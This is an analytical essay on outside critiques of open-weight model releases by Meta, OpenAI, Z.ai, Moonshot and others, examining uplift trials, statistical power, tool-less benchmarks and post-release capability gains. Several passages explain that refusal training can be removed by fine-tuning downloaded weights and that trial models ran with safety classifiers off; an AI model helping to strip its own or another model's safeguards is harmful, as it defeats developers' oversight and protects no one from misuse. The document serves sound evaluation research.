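# Outside critiques of claims that open-weight AI releases add no catastrophic risk

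## What open-weight developers have claimed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI have all published open-weight models since 2024. Most of them said that testing had found no serious help towards a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or that the release would add little to what attackers already had. Safety researchers, watchdog groups and biosecurity specialists have disputed what the tests can show. The developers did not all claim the same thing, so the wording of each claim matters.

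"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts matter little for misuse, because the weights hold the result of a very expensive training process and whoever has them can adapt the model cheaply.

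A company that keeps its weights private sells access through an app or a programming interface. Every request passes through computers the company controls, so it can screen and record requests, close accounts or swap in a safer model. Publishing the weights ends that control. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Copies also spread fast. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 on the hosting site Hugging Face shows about 410,000 downloads in one month. Licence terms are a poor substitute for control. Meta's licence ruled out military uses, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models served Chinese military purposes.

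Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. This changes a model's behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. Because anyone can edit the weights, a user can undo the refusal training by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples the user chooses. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the company's two open-weight models and their safety tests, warns that a determined attacker might fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals or to "directly optimize for harm". The second danger is separate because it involves giving the model a new ability rather than unlocking one it already has.

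The protections that Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3 in August 2026 included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks, according to the news digest *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Screening and monitoring protect a service that Z.ai runs, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them and can train the refusals away. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public.

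Nearly all these disputes use the word "uplift", which means how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with the model than with the tools they already had. Uplift depends on the person and the tools as well as the model, so a trained virologist may learn nothing from a model that teaches a novice a great deal. Meta (2025) based the release rules in its Frontier AI Framework on uplift. It committed to release a model that gives no significant uplift towards its listed attack scenarios, to withhold one that does, and to stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" a scenario if Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta admitted in a footnote that evaluation science is "not sufficiently robust as to provide definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Senior managers therefore make the final judgement, with advice from experts.

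### Absolute and marginal claims

An absolute claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, regardless of what rival models can do. The developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back, and reports that the model falls below it. OpenAI calls its threshold "High". Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, the company trained private copies of it for biological and cyber misuse, and concluded that even these stayed below that threshold.

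A marginal claim is about how much risk one release adds. It can be true of a very dangerous model if attackers can already get another that is just as dangerous. OpenAI also made this claim, but only for biology, where gpt-oss-120b had shown the most ability. The company found that on most of the biology tests, some existing open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level.

Marginal claims need a baseline, and developers have picked different ones. OpenAI compared its model with other open models, which an attacker could download just as easily. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Despite the word "absolute", this is a marginal claim, and its baseline includes closed models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter summary of the company's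 announcement, gives the supporting argument that the new model remains behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months. But an attacker uses a closed model through an account that its developer can monitor and close, so a company could publish the most dangerous downloadable model in the world and still meet Moonshot's standard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot also compared the model with an open rival, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which did better on Moonshot's in-house hacking test. If those scores hold up, Moonshot meets the stricter baseline of other open models too, at least on that test.

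A single policy can also mix the two kinds of claim. Meta's thresholds look absolute, but the company counts a catastrophic outcome only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody can currently cause it at the same scale, cost and skill level with existing tools. Meta added that it might drop outcomes that no longer meet its criteria. Taken literally, this means that once other companies' models make an attack feasible, Meta can stop counting that attack, and a later Meta model with the same ability would no longer cross the threshold.

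### The claims, release by release

Words in quotation marks are the developers' own; the rest is paraphrase.

| Release | What the developer claimed | Kind of claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, July 2024) | The model gives no significant uplift in planning chemical or biological attacks | Marginal, compared with internet access | An uplift trial: people planned attacks with and without the model |
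| Llama 4 (Meta, April 2025) | No plausible route to a catastrophic cyberattack; no stated conclusion on chemical and biological weapons. Two months earlier Meta had written that catastrophic outcomes "do not reflect current capabilities of our models" | Absolute | A description of tests, without results |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | OpenAI found that the larger model "did not reach High capability in Biological and Chemical Risk or Cyber risk"; in biology it was "unlikely that this release significantly advances the state of the art" | Absolute; marginal for biology only | Benchmarks, adversarial fine-tuning, outside review of the method |
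| Code World Model (Meta, September 2025) | The model adds no frontier risk to what is already available | Marginal | Benchmark comparisons with other open models |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, August 2026) | In *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" | Neither | Capability benchmarks; a delay and added safeguards |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, October 2026) | AsiaOne quotes the aim not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" | Marginal, for cyber | Removal of cyber-related training data; an in-house hacking test |

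Meta's claim for Llama 3.1 fits the scheme least well. A trial that uses internet access as the baseline can show that a model adds little to a search engine, but not how the model compares with other AI models. Meta put little on record about Llama 4. The sentence in its framework predates the release and describes the company's models in general, so it is not a finding about Llama 4. Özcan and colleagues observed that Meta had published no assessment of the new models against that framework, and that the framework did not require one.

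Z.ai is the clearest case of a developer that claimed less than "no catastrophic uplift". In its model card, it advertises GLM-5.3 as state of the art at discovering vulnerabilities and reports that the model more than doubled its predecessor's results on benchmarks of exploitation, the step from finding a flaw to using it. The card includes no safety test. Z.ai justified the release by its precautions and the benefit to defenders. It held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, gave selected security partners early access, and said that its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delayed open release on safety grounds before, a remark also carried in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US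 Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Critics can reasonably dispute whether the safeguards worked, but not accuse Z.ai of hiding a capability it advertised. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call the safeguards not meaningful in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic.

Moonshot took an intermediate position. It removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. But it did not describe the model as harmless, and said the released version is still far better than the earlier Kimi K3 at exploiting real software flaws. Like Z.ai, Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, because more organisations can inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

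OpenAI made the absolute claim for both cyber and biology in 2025, but the two Chinese companies did not make it for cyber in 2026. This is probably more because models had become stronger than because the companies were more scrupulous. The later statements are harder to refute, since a developer who concedes the ability has only the comparison or the safeguards left to defend.

### From a test score to a safe release

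Suppose a developer tests a model before publishing it and gets a low score on some dangerous skill. To conclude that publication is safe, the developer has to hold four things, each resting on the one before:

1. The released version scores low on the test.
2. No version that anyone could make from the weights would be much more capable.
3. An attacker using the best such version would gain nothing substantial over the tools already to hand.
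4. The release will not lead to a catastrophe.

It is hard to infer a limit on every possible version of a model from the score, for two reasons. First, the test may have understated what the model can do, perhaps because the testers gave it no tools or too little time to reason. Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's full ability elicitation, and a low score after weak elicitation means little. Second, people may retrain or otherwise alter the weights later. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to act as an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a large computing budget. Meta, in its report on Code World Model, assumed that a malicious user "is not an expert in large language model development" and left out such retraining. That assumption is difficult to defend for a downloadable model, because a single expert can retrain it and publish the altered copy for everyone else. Even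 OpenAI's approach covers only the methods its staff thought of and could afford, and people with better methods can still use the weights years later.

Developers who claim that a model adds no catastrophic risk have to infer what a person can achieve with it from the limits of its abilities, and this inference can be wrong in either direction. Someone with no laboratory skill may fail however well the model answers written questions, while a mediocre model may be enough to help someone who is stuck on a single step. Uplift trials test this inference directly by having people use the model, whereas benchmarks address it only by analogy.

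The last inference is that if a model provides no substantial gain, it will not lead to a catastrophe. Meta is unusually explicit about this reasoning. Each of its threat scenarios describes an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so Meta reasons that if the model cannot uniquely enable that part, the catastrophe cannot happen by that route. This logic is sound for the routes on Meta's list but doesn't cover any others, and Meta expects that it may have to add new ones.

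A developer can argue that a new model adds little marginal risk without knowing how dangerous it or the comparison model is. If testers give both models the same imperfect test under the same conditions, the test's flaws may affect both results about equally. The argument then depends on the choice of comparison model and on whether the testers treated both models alike.

Critics dispute different steps in this argument. Some object that a trial had too few participants to detect a real effect, others that the model had no tools during a benchmark run or that nobody tried fine-tuning it, and others that the developer published too little for anyone to check. Any one of these objections, if correct, defeats the developer's argument, but showing that the model is dangerous requires separate evidence.

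### Who the critics are

The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman has used the website AI Lab Watch to track AI companies' safety practices, including how well they test for dangerous capabilities. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' risk management and develops methods for quantifying risk. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, pressed for binding federal rules on the most advanced models. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. SecureBio works to prevent engineered pandemics and builds tests of what AI models know about virology. Epoch AI studies trends in AI, including how far open models lag behind closed ones, which it estimated in 2024 at roughly 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

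Some of these groups are more independent of the developers than others. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI brought in METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. They saw an early draft of the research paper and unpublished details of the data and test set-ups, and spent an hour questioning the researchers who wrote the paper. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. SecureBio was more closely involved than the others, as it also supplied 350 virology questions for the tests and ran its own assessment. Such reviewers see material that the public doesn't, but the developer decides what to show them and which advice to take. Anthropic's researchers had no such arrangement with Z.ai, though they work for a company that sells a rival product.

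## Human trials with small samples

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes uplift trials as increasingly important because models are nearing the top scores on many benchmarks, and trials with people can set harder tasks that are closer to the real danger. But such trials are slow and expensive. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, identified recruitment, realism and statistical power as key difficulties, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Critics of the developers' trials have complained most about statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

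### Meta's weapons-planning trial

Meta based its claim about Llama 3.1 and chemical and biological weapons on a trial it describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack, covering how to acquire an agent, produce it, turn it into a weapon and deliver it. Some teams had two low-skill members with no formal training, and others had two moderate-skill members with some training and practical experience in science or operations.

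Control teams had only the internet, while the other teams also had a Llama 3 model that Meta had connected to web search, code execution and hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each stage of each plan for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. They reached their scores through a Delphi process, a structured way of combining expert judgements over several rounds, and Meta pooled the stage scores into one total.

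Meta found no significant uplift overall, or when it analyzed the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter models separately, or the chemical and biological scenarios separately. After checking the results with outside specialists, it judged that there was a low risk of the release making chemical or biological attacks more likely.

The design was good in several ways. It had a proper internet-only control, and the model came with useful tools. The preloaded papers gave the Llama teams an advantage over the control teams, which should have made uplift easier to find. The reporting was much worse. Meta did not publish the number of teams, their average scores, or any range of uncertainty. It mentions a "robust power analysis" showing that the sample was large enough, but that depends on the size of the effect the trial was meant to detect, which Meta did not state.

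### What "no significant uplift" rules out

A significance test measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference. If the answer is more than 5% of the time, researchers conventionally call the result "not significant". This can happen because the model was useless, or because it helped but too few people took part for the effect to stand out from the ordinary differences between them.

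A developer that reports only "no significant uplift" could have measured a 70% improvement, as Anthropic's trials of its closed Claude models show. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a critique from MIT by Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), tabulates the published uplift trials and, where possible, gives each result as the score with the model divided by the score without it. In one Anthropic trial, people drafting plans to acquire biological weapons scored 1.7 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4 as without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the stronger Claude Opus 4, the ratio was 2.5, which was significant. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced a significant ratio of 2.1 in one trial and a non-significant 1.5 in another.

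A confidence interval would be much more informative, since it gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend going further with an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how much uplift would matter for safety and claim safety only if the data rule out an uplift that large. The critics give a fivefold improvement as an example of such a limit. They also want trials to have 95% power, because missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. Meta reported neither a confidence interval nor an equivalence test.

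### How large an effect could Meta have missed?

The size of a trial determines the smallest effect it can reliably detect. Suppose there are n teams in each of two groups, and that scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ, a measure of how widely they spread. If researchers repeated the trial many times, the gap between the two group averages would vary by luck, with a standard error of σ × √(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. For the observed gap to clear that bar in 80% of trials, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Adding the two gives 2.8, so:

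smallest reliably detectable difference = 2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

Meta did not publish the sample size of the weapons trial, but it used 62 volunteers in a separate hacking trial. If the weapons trial was the same size, it would have had 31 teams, or an average of 15.5 per group, and the smallest detectable difference would be 2.8 × √(2/15.5), or about one standard deviation. An effect that large would lift an average team above 84% of the control teams. If half the teams were low-skill and half moderate-skill, the smallest detectable difference within either skill group would be about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to lift an average team above 92% of its controls.

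Suppose the model raised scores by half a standard deviation, enough to move a team from the middle of the control group to above 69% of it. That would be a considerable gain for someone planning an attack, but a trial with 31 teams would detect it only about 28% of the time. Detecting it with 80% power would take 63 teams in each group, or 252 people in total. The 95% power that the MIT critics want would take 104 teams in each group, or 416 people in total.

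Meta's separate results for each model and each type of weapon add little reassurance, because each split leaves fewer teams to compare, so only a larger effect would show up.

Vaccaro and colleagues list the Llama 3 paper among the "under-powered designs" that dominate the field. They cannot know whether the weapons trial was under-powered, because their own table records its sample size as "not provided". Meta may have recruited several hundred people. But Meta made the safety claim and has the figures, so it is reasonable to give the claim less credence because Meta omitted them. The critics have shown that the trial cannot support Meta's public safety claim, although they have not shown that Llama 3 gave anyone dangerous help.

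### The hacking trial

The 62 volunteers in the hacking trial all came from inside Meta. Half were experienced in attacking computer systems and half were novices. Each attempted one simulated attack with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the internet and the largest Llama 3 model. Meta compared how many phases of each attack they completed and reported "insignificant uplift" for both experts and novices.

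Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation between individuals, and the smallest detectable average change for n people becomes 2.8/√n standard deviations of the individual changes. That is 0.36 for all 62 people and 0.50 for either group of 31, both reasonably small for a study of this kind.

The arithmetic only accounts for chance, but the results could also have been biased because everyone used the model second. Practice on the first challenge could have made the model look more useful than it was, and a slightly harder second challenge could have hidden a real benefit. Recruiting more volunteers would not have fixed either problem. Researchers usually address this by giving half the volunteers the model first and swapping the challenges around, but Meta does not describe doing this.

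In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, the cyber-risk companion to the Llama 3 paper, Meta security researchers Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that success rates varied greatly and that possible confounding factors meant "only large effect sizes can be detected". They also report marginal benefits for novices. The short account in the Llama 3 paper, which most readers would see instead, omits both qualifications.

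Using staff as volunteers makes the result harder to apply to real attackers. A "novice" at a large technology company probably knows more about computers than most beginners. That knowledge might mean they gain less from the model, or practice with such tools might mean they gain more. Critics sometimes raise a similar worry about the weapons trial, but Meta does not say that its participants were employees. Meta also does not say that it removed the model's refusals for that trial, which anyone with the weights could do.

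Meta tested a Llama 3 model from July 2024. Less than a year later, Anthropic found a significant result with Claude Opus 4 on a broadly similar planning task. Even a flawless trial of Llama 3 would provide little evidence about an open-weight model released in 2026.

### From written plans to laboratory work

Participants in Meta's weapons trial had to write a plan but didn't have to make anything. This could bias the result in either direction. The trial may overstate the risk, because a plan may be useless to someone without laboratory skill, or understate it, because a model might help most when things go wrong in the laboratory.

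Laboratory trials are rare, and the early ones were very small or brief. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), participants attempted a three-day procedure with either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT, and could start again if they failed. One more person succeeded with ChatGPT than without it, a difference too small to tell us much.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a far larger randomised trial. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people worked through 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use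 any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

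Only four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times as high.

Readers can use the trial's published interval to see which effect sizes the result excludes, which they cannot do with Meta's paper. The interval excludes the fivefold improvement that the MIT critics offered as an example of a safety limit, but it does not exclude a doubling. Whether the trial is reassuring depends on how large an improvement one thinks would be dangerous, and no developer or regulator has settled that for novices in a laboratory.

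Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was underpowered. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but both groups fell far short, with only nine successes among 153 participants. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. About 13 people in the AI group would have had to finish, instead of four, for the result to be statistically significant.

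The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session the gap was 79.7% against 62.5%, which was significant.
- People with AI succeeded at that task about six days sooner.
- When the researchers broke the laboratory tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
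- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

These figures need some caution because the researchers decided on the pooled analysis after seeing the low completion rates, and because when a trial has many outcomes, one may look significant by chance. But nearly all the outcomes point the same way, so it would be odd to read the trial as evidence of no effect at all.

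The participants' records may also explain why AI did not help more. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than to follow a written description.

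AI helped people much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In a study published by Scale Labs, novices answered questions on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They used models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. The contrast supports developers who say that high scores on biology questions exaggerate the danger. It also weakens one complaint against Meta, because if AI provides more uplift in written work than in laboratory work, that uplift should have been easier to detect in a planning exercise.

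### What the laboratory trial lends to developers

A developer can fairly cite Hong and colleagues as evidence that the best models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do alone in a laboratory within eight weeks. This evidence is especially useful because the models were stronger than Llama 3 and had fewer safeguards than the public versions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, it added protections because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific backgrounds. The trial does not show that adding them was a mistake, since the interval still includes a doubling.

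The finding gives much weaker support to releases in late 2026. The trial paper warns against using it as an estimate of the worst case, and mentions newer biology-specific systems that make fewer errors in analysing sequences. Such errors were a major obstacle for the trial's participants. By November 2026, 11 of 13 open-weight models in one developer's tests had solved all ten problems in a DNA-design set at least once in three attempts. This is only a benchmark result, but it concerns the kind of work in which the 2025 models served people poorly.

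The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists, groups working together, or someone who spends a year on the problem. It measured an average, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the safety question concerns the worst case, a determined attacker, more than the typical user. If a model gave no help to 95 people in a hundred and a great deal of help to the other five, the average would barely change.

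### Missing control groups, on both sides

Researchers who warn about open models have run weak trials too. In 2023 a group that included SecureBio staff asked people with college to graduate-level knowledge of biology to find out how someone might obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants used Meta's Llama 2 and a copy that the researchers had trained on virology material and trained not to refuse requests. They found several of the necessary steps, but not all. The researchers took this as a warning about releasing the weights of future models.

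The study had no internet-only group, and *Propaganda or Science*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that it could not show what the model had added. The researchers had drawn up their own checklist of steps from online sources and scientific publications, so the information was available without Llama 2. The essay also objected to a statement added in the paper's second version, that the virology training had taught the model nothing useful. It was unclear how the researchers knew this, since they had run no experiment comparing the two kinds of modified model.

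The essay's more serious criticism was that a study without a control group could never have found open models safe, so it was not evidence that they are dangerous. This seems right. At best, the researchers had shown that Llama 2 could repeat some dangerous information to people who asked for it.

One of the authors replied on the forum, conceding that a search-engine control would have made the study substantially more rigorous and saying that the team had considered one but decided against it. The author also agreed that the results did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by the warning about future models. The author argued that these models would be valuable less for supplying secret facts than for explaining published ones as an expert would, at low cost, and that anyone who expects them to speed up ordinary biology should also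 expect them to speed up its misuse. This argument is reasonable, but it does not depend on the experiment, which adds almost no support for it.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) generalise this complaint in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which reviews the published evidence and finds it largely speculative, or limited in its methods and openness. They criticise a 2023 study that warned of danger after three small groups of students questioned chatbots, again with no internet-only comparison. When researchers at RAND and OpenAI added that comparison, neither team found a statistically significant uplift. The reviewers also stress that an attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Several of them worked for Cohere and Mistral AI, companies that publish open-weight models, but their criticisms of the studies can be checked and are mostly sound.

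Peppin and colleagues write that the available evidence suggests current language models do not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack, but their own conclusion relies largely on non-significant results from small trials. RAND's trial had four to six teams in each group, and OpenAI's had 25 people in each. By the formula above, the smallest differences the trials could reliably detect were about 1.8 and 0.8 standard deviations, respectively. These results make a very large effect from the models of 2023 unlikely, but they do not rule out a moderate one. Peppin and colleagues do say that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI adds to biological risk, and they do not extend their conclusion to later models.

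Another trial without an internet-only control group appeared in November 2026, this time in support of a release. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of Beam, the American company's first open-weight model. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3.

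Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledged that the sample was small, that the difference was not statistically significant and that nobody had tested the plans in a laboratory. It nevertheless wrote that it could "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

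That conclusion does not follow, because measuring the uplift from either model requires knowing how people do without it. The trial was also far too small to establish that success is rare. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The person who scored 56 deserves more attention than the averages do, since this is the kind of case a safety test should detect.

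The comparison with Kimi K3 can support a claim about marginal risk, but only weakly. If the top scorer had swapped groups with a Beam user who scored zero, and both had kept their scores, Beam users would have averaged 6.0 and Kimi K3 users 1.0.

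## Benchmark scores taken without tools

Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark, more often than trials with people. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A low score looks like evidence of safety, because a model that cannot solve the test problems presumably cannot help with the harder problems of a real attack.

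A score of 5% shows only that the model can solve at least 5% of the problems. It might have solved far more with room to reason, a way to run code or a second attempt. A claim of safety needs an upper bound on the model's ability, and the score gives only a lower bound. Suppose a model scores s, better testing would add g, and the developer would start to worry at a score of T. The developer can call the model safe only if s + g is below T. Testers measure s directly but have to estimate g, which for an open-weight model includes gains from whatever people learn to do with the weights after release.

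### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

Google researchers showed how large g can be when they reran some of Meta's hacking tests in 2024. Meta had published the tests that April, alongside the first Llama 3 models. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024) describes a generator that wrote programs of about 100 lines, each with a planted flaw. The model had to supply an input that exploited the flaw. Because the programs were new, no model could have memorised the answers. The generator also produced a working solution to each exercise, so all of them were solvable.

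One set of exercises involved buffer overflows, in which an overlong input spills into neighbouring memory. A model earned half a point for changing the neighbouring value and a full point for changing it to the required one. Most of the models Meta tested, from the Llama, Code Llama and GPT families, scored zero on this set. Most also scored zero on a set of database attacks, although GPT-4 scored 20%. Bhatt and colleagues noticed that models better at coding scored higher, and they expected scores to rise. But they concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

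Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown software flaws, objected to how Meta had posed the problems. The model received a whole program and had to reply with a single string in a fixed format, without writing out any reasoning. Human researchers run the program, see that an input has failed and try something else, but the model could not.

Their own system, Project Naptime, gave the model a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter, a debugger for watching the program run, and a way to submit an answer for automatic checking. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. They also reran Meta's original prompt and allowed both methods up to 20 separate attempts, so readers can see where the improvement came from. The table gives their buffer-overflow scores.

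| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

Critics of Meta usually quote a rise from 5% to 100%. The 5% is the score Meta published for GPT-4 Turbo, and the 100% is the best of ten attempts in Naptime, so part of the rise comes from the extra attempts. With one attempt each, the score rose from 2% to 71%. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 20%, all of it from half-solved exercises, so most of the gain came from reasoning and tools. Counting the best of several attempts is fair here because an attacker can see at once whether an input worked.

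On a second set of exercises, covering other memory errors, the best score rose from 24% to 76%. This overstates the improvement, because Glazunov and Brand had also changed the test environment to detect crashes more reliably, and some of the programs had an easy crash that Meta had not intended. With the easy crash removed and the same crash detection for both methods, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% with Meta's prompt and 55% with Naptime, each over 20 attempts.

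The table also complicates claims about marginal risk, because it shows that a flaw in a test can distort two models' scores by different amounts. Over 20 attempts with Meta's prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 19% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2%. Glazunov and Brand explain that the GPT models gave more varied answers, so they were more likely to land in the half-point range by chance. With tools, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 99% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21%, so a developer who relied on the first comparison would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

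Project Naptime did not show that Meta's models were dangerous. Glazunov and Brand tested no Llama model, and they wrote that substantial progress was still needed before such tools would matter in a security researcher's daily work. Their exercises always contained a flaw, and the model always knew where to send its input, whereas much of real security research is finding the right place to look. Meta's conclusion about the models of early 2024 may well have been true, but the scores were poor evidence for it because a model that could solve every buffer-overflow exercise would have scored almost as low.

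### What Meta changed afterwards

Meta released the next version, CyberSecEval 3, with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, a month after the Google post. Wan and colleagues cited Naptime and listed the lack of tools as a limitation, acknowledging that tools could raise the scores. They kept the old method for the exploitation exercises and left tools for future work. The largest Llama 3 model beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22% on these exercises. That result should have made Meta less confident, because GPT-4 Turbo had solved every buffer overflow once it had tools. Wan and colleagues instead judged that language models still gave no "dramatic uplift" in this area.

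Meta could have delayed the conclusion until it had run the better test. It already knew how to connect Llama 3 to tools, because it had given the model web search and code execution in its weapons-planning trial. But a month was not long to rebuild a test suite, and Meta deserves some credit for publishing the exercises, because Google could not have rerun them otherwise.

Another CyberSecEval 3 test let Llama 3 act by issuing commands from one computer to attack another, in 85 runs that imitated the stages of a ransomware attack. It found open network services but failed to exploit any. This is better evidence than the exploitation exercises because the model received the result of each command before choosing the next. Wan and colleagues admitted that they had not tried prompts that encourage step-by-step reasoning or planning, and that skilled attackers might do better with such prompts,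 further training of the model or a more elaborate agent. They still rated the risk as low because of the model's "very limited assessed capabilities".

Meta had improved its methods by the time it tested Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests in which each model could use Python and a Bash command line. The models had ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge and a generous allowance for reasoning. Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 problems in Cybench, a public set of professional-level hacking challenges. The three other open models tested solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines, even with hints about the intermediate steps.

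Meta warned that the models might have performed better with richer tools. The Naptime results show that such tools could also have changed the ranking. That seems unlikely to overturn Meta's claim, because Code World Model was the smallest of the four models, and Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to use a complex set of tools. Meta also noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting a challenge. If that was a mild form of refusal, the comparison model was more capable than its score indicated, which supports Meta's argument that Code World Model added nothing new.

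### Gains after release

Even an excellent test measures a model with the techniques available at the time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways to improve a model after its initial training. These include teaching it to use tools, prompting it better, placing it in a program that organises its work (a scaffold), having it choose among several answers, and generating better data for further training.

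To compare such different methods, they estimated each one's compute-equivalent gain. The gain is 5 if a model with the improvement performs as well as an unimproved model trained with five times the computing power. Most of the improvements they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training run, so many people besides the developer could afford it. The estimates are only a rough guide to any particular dangerous skill, because they come from published results rather than new experiments and the gains vary by task.

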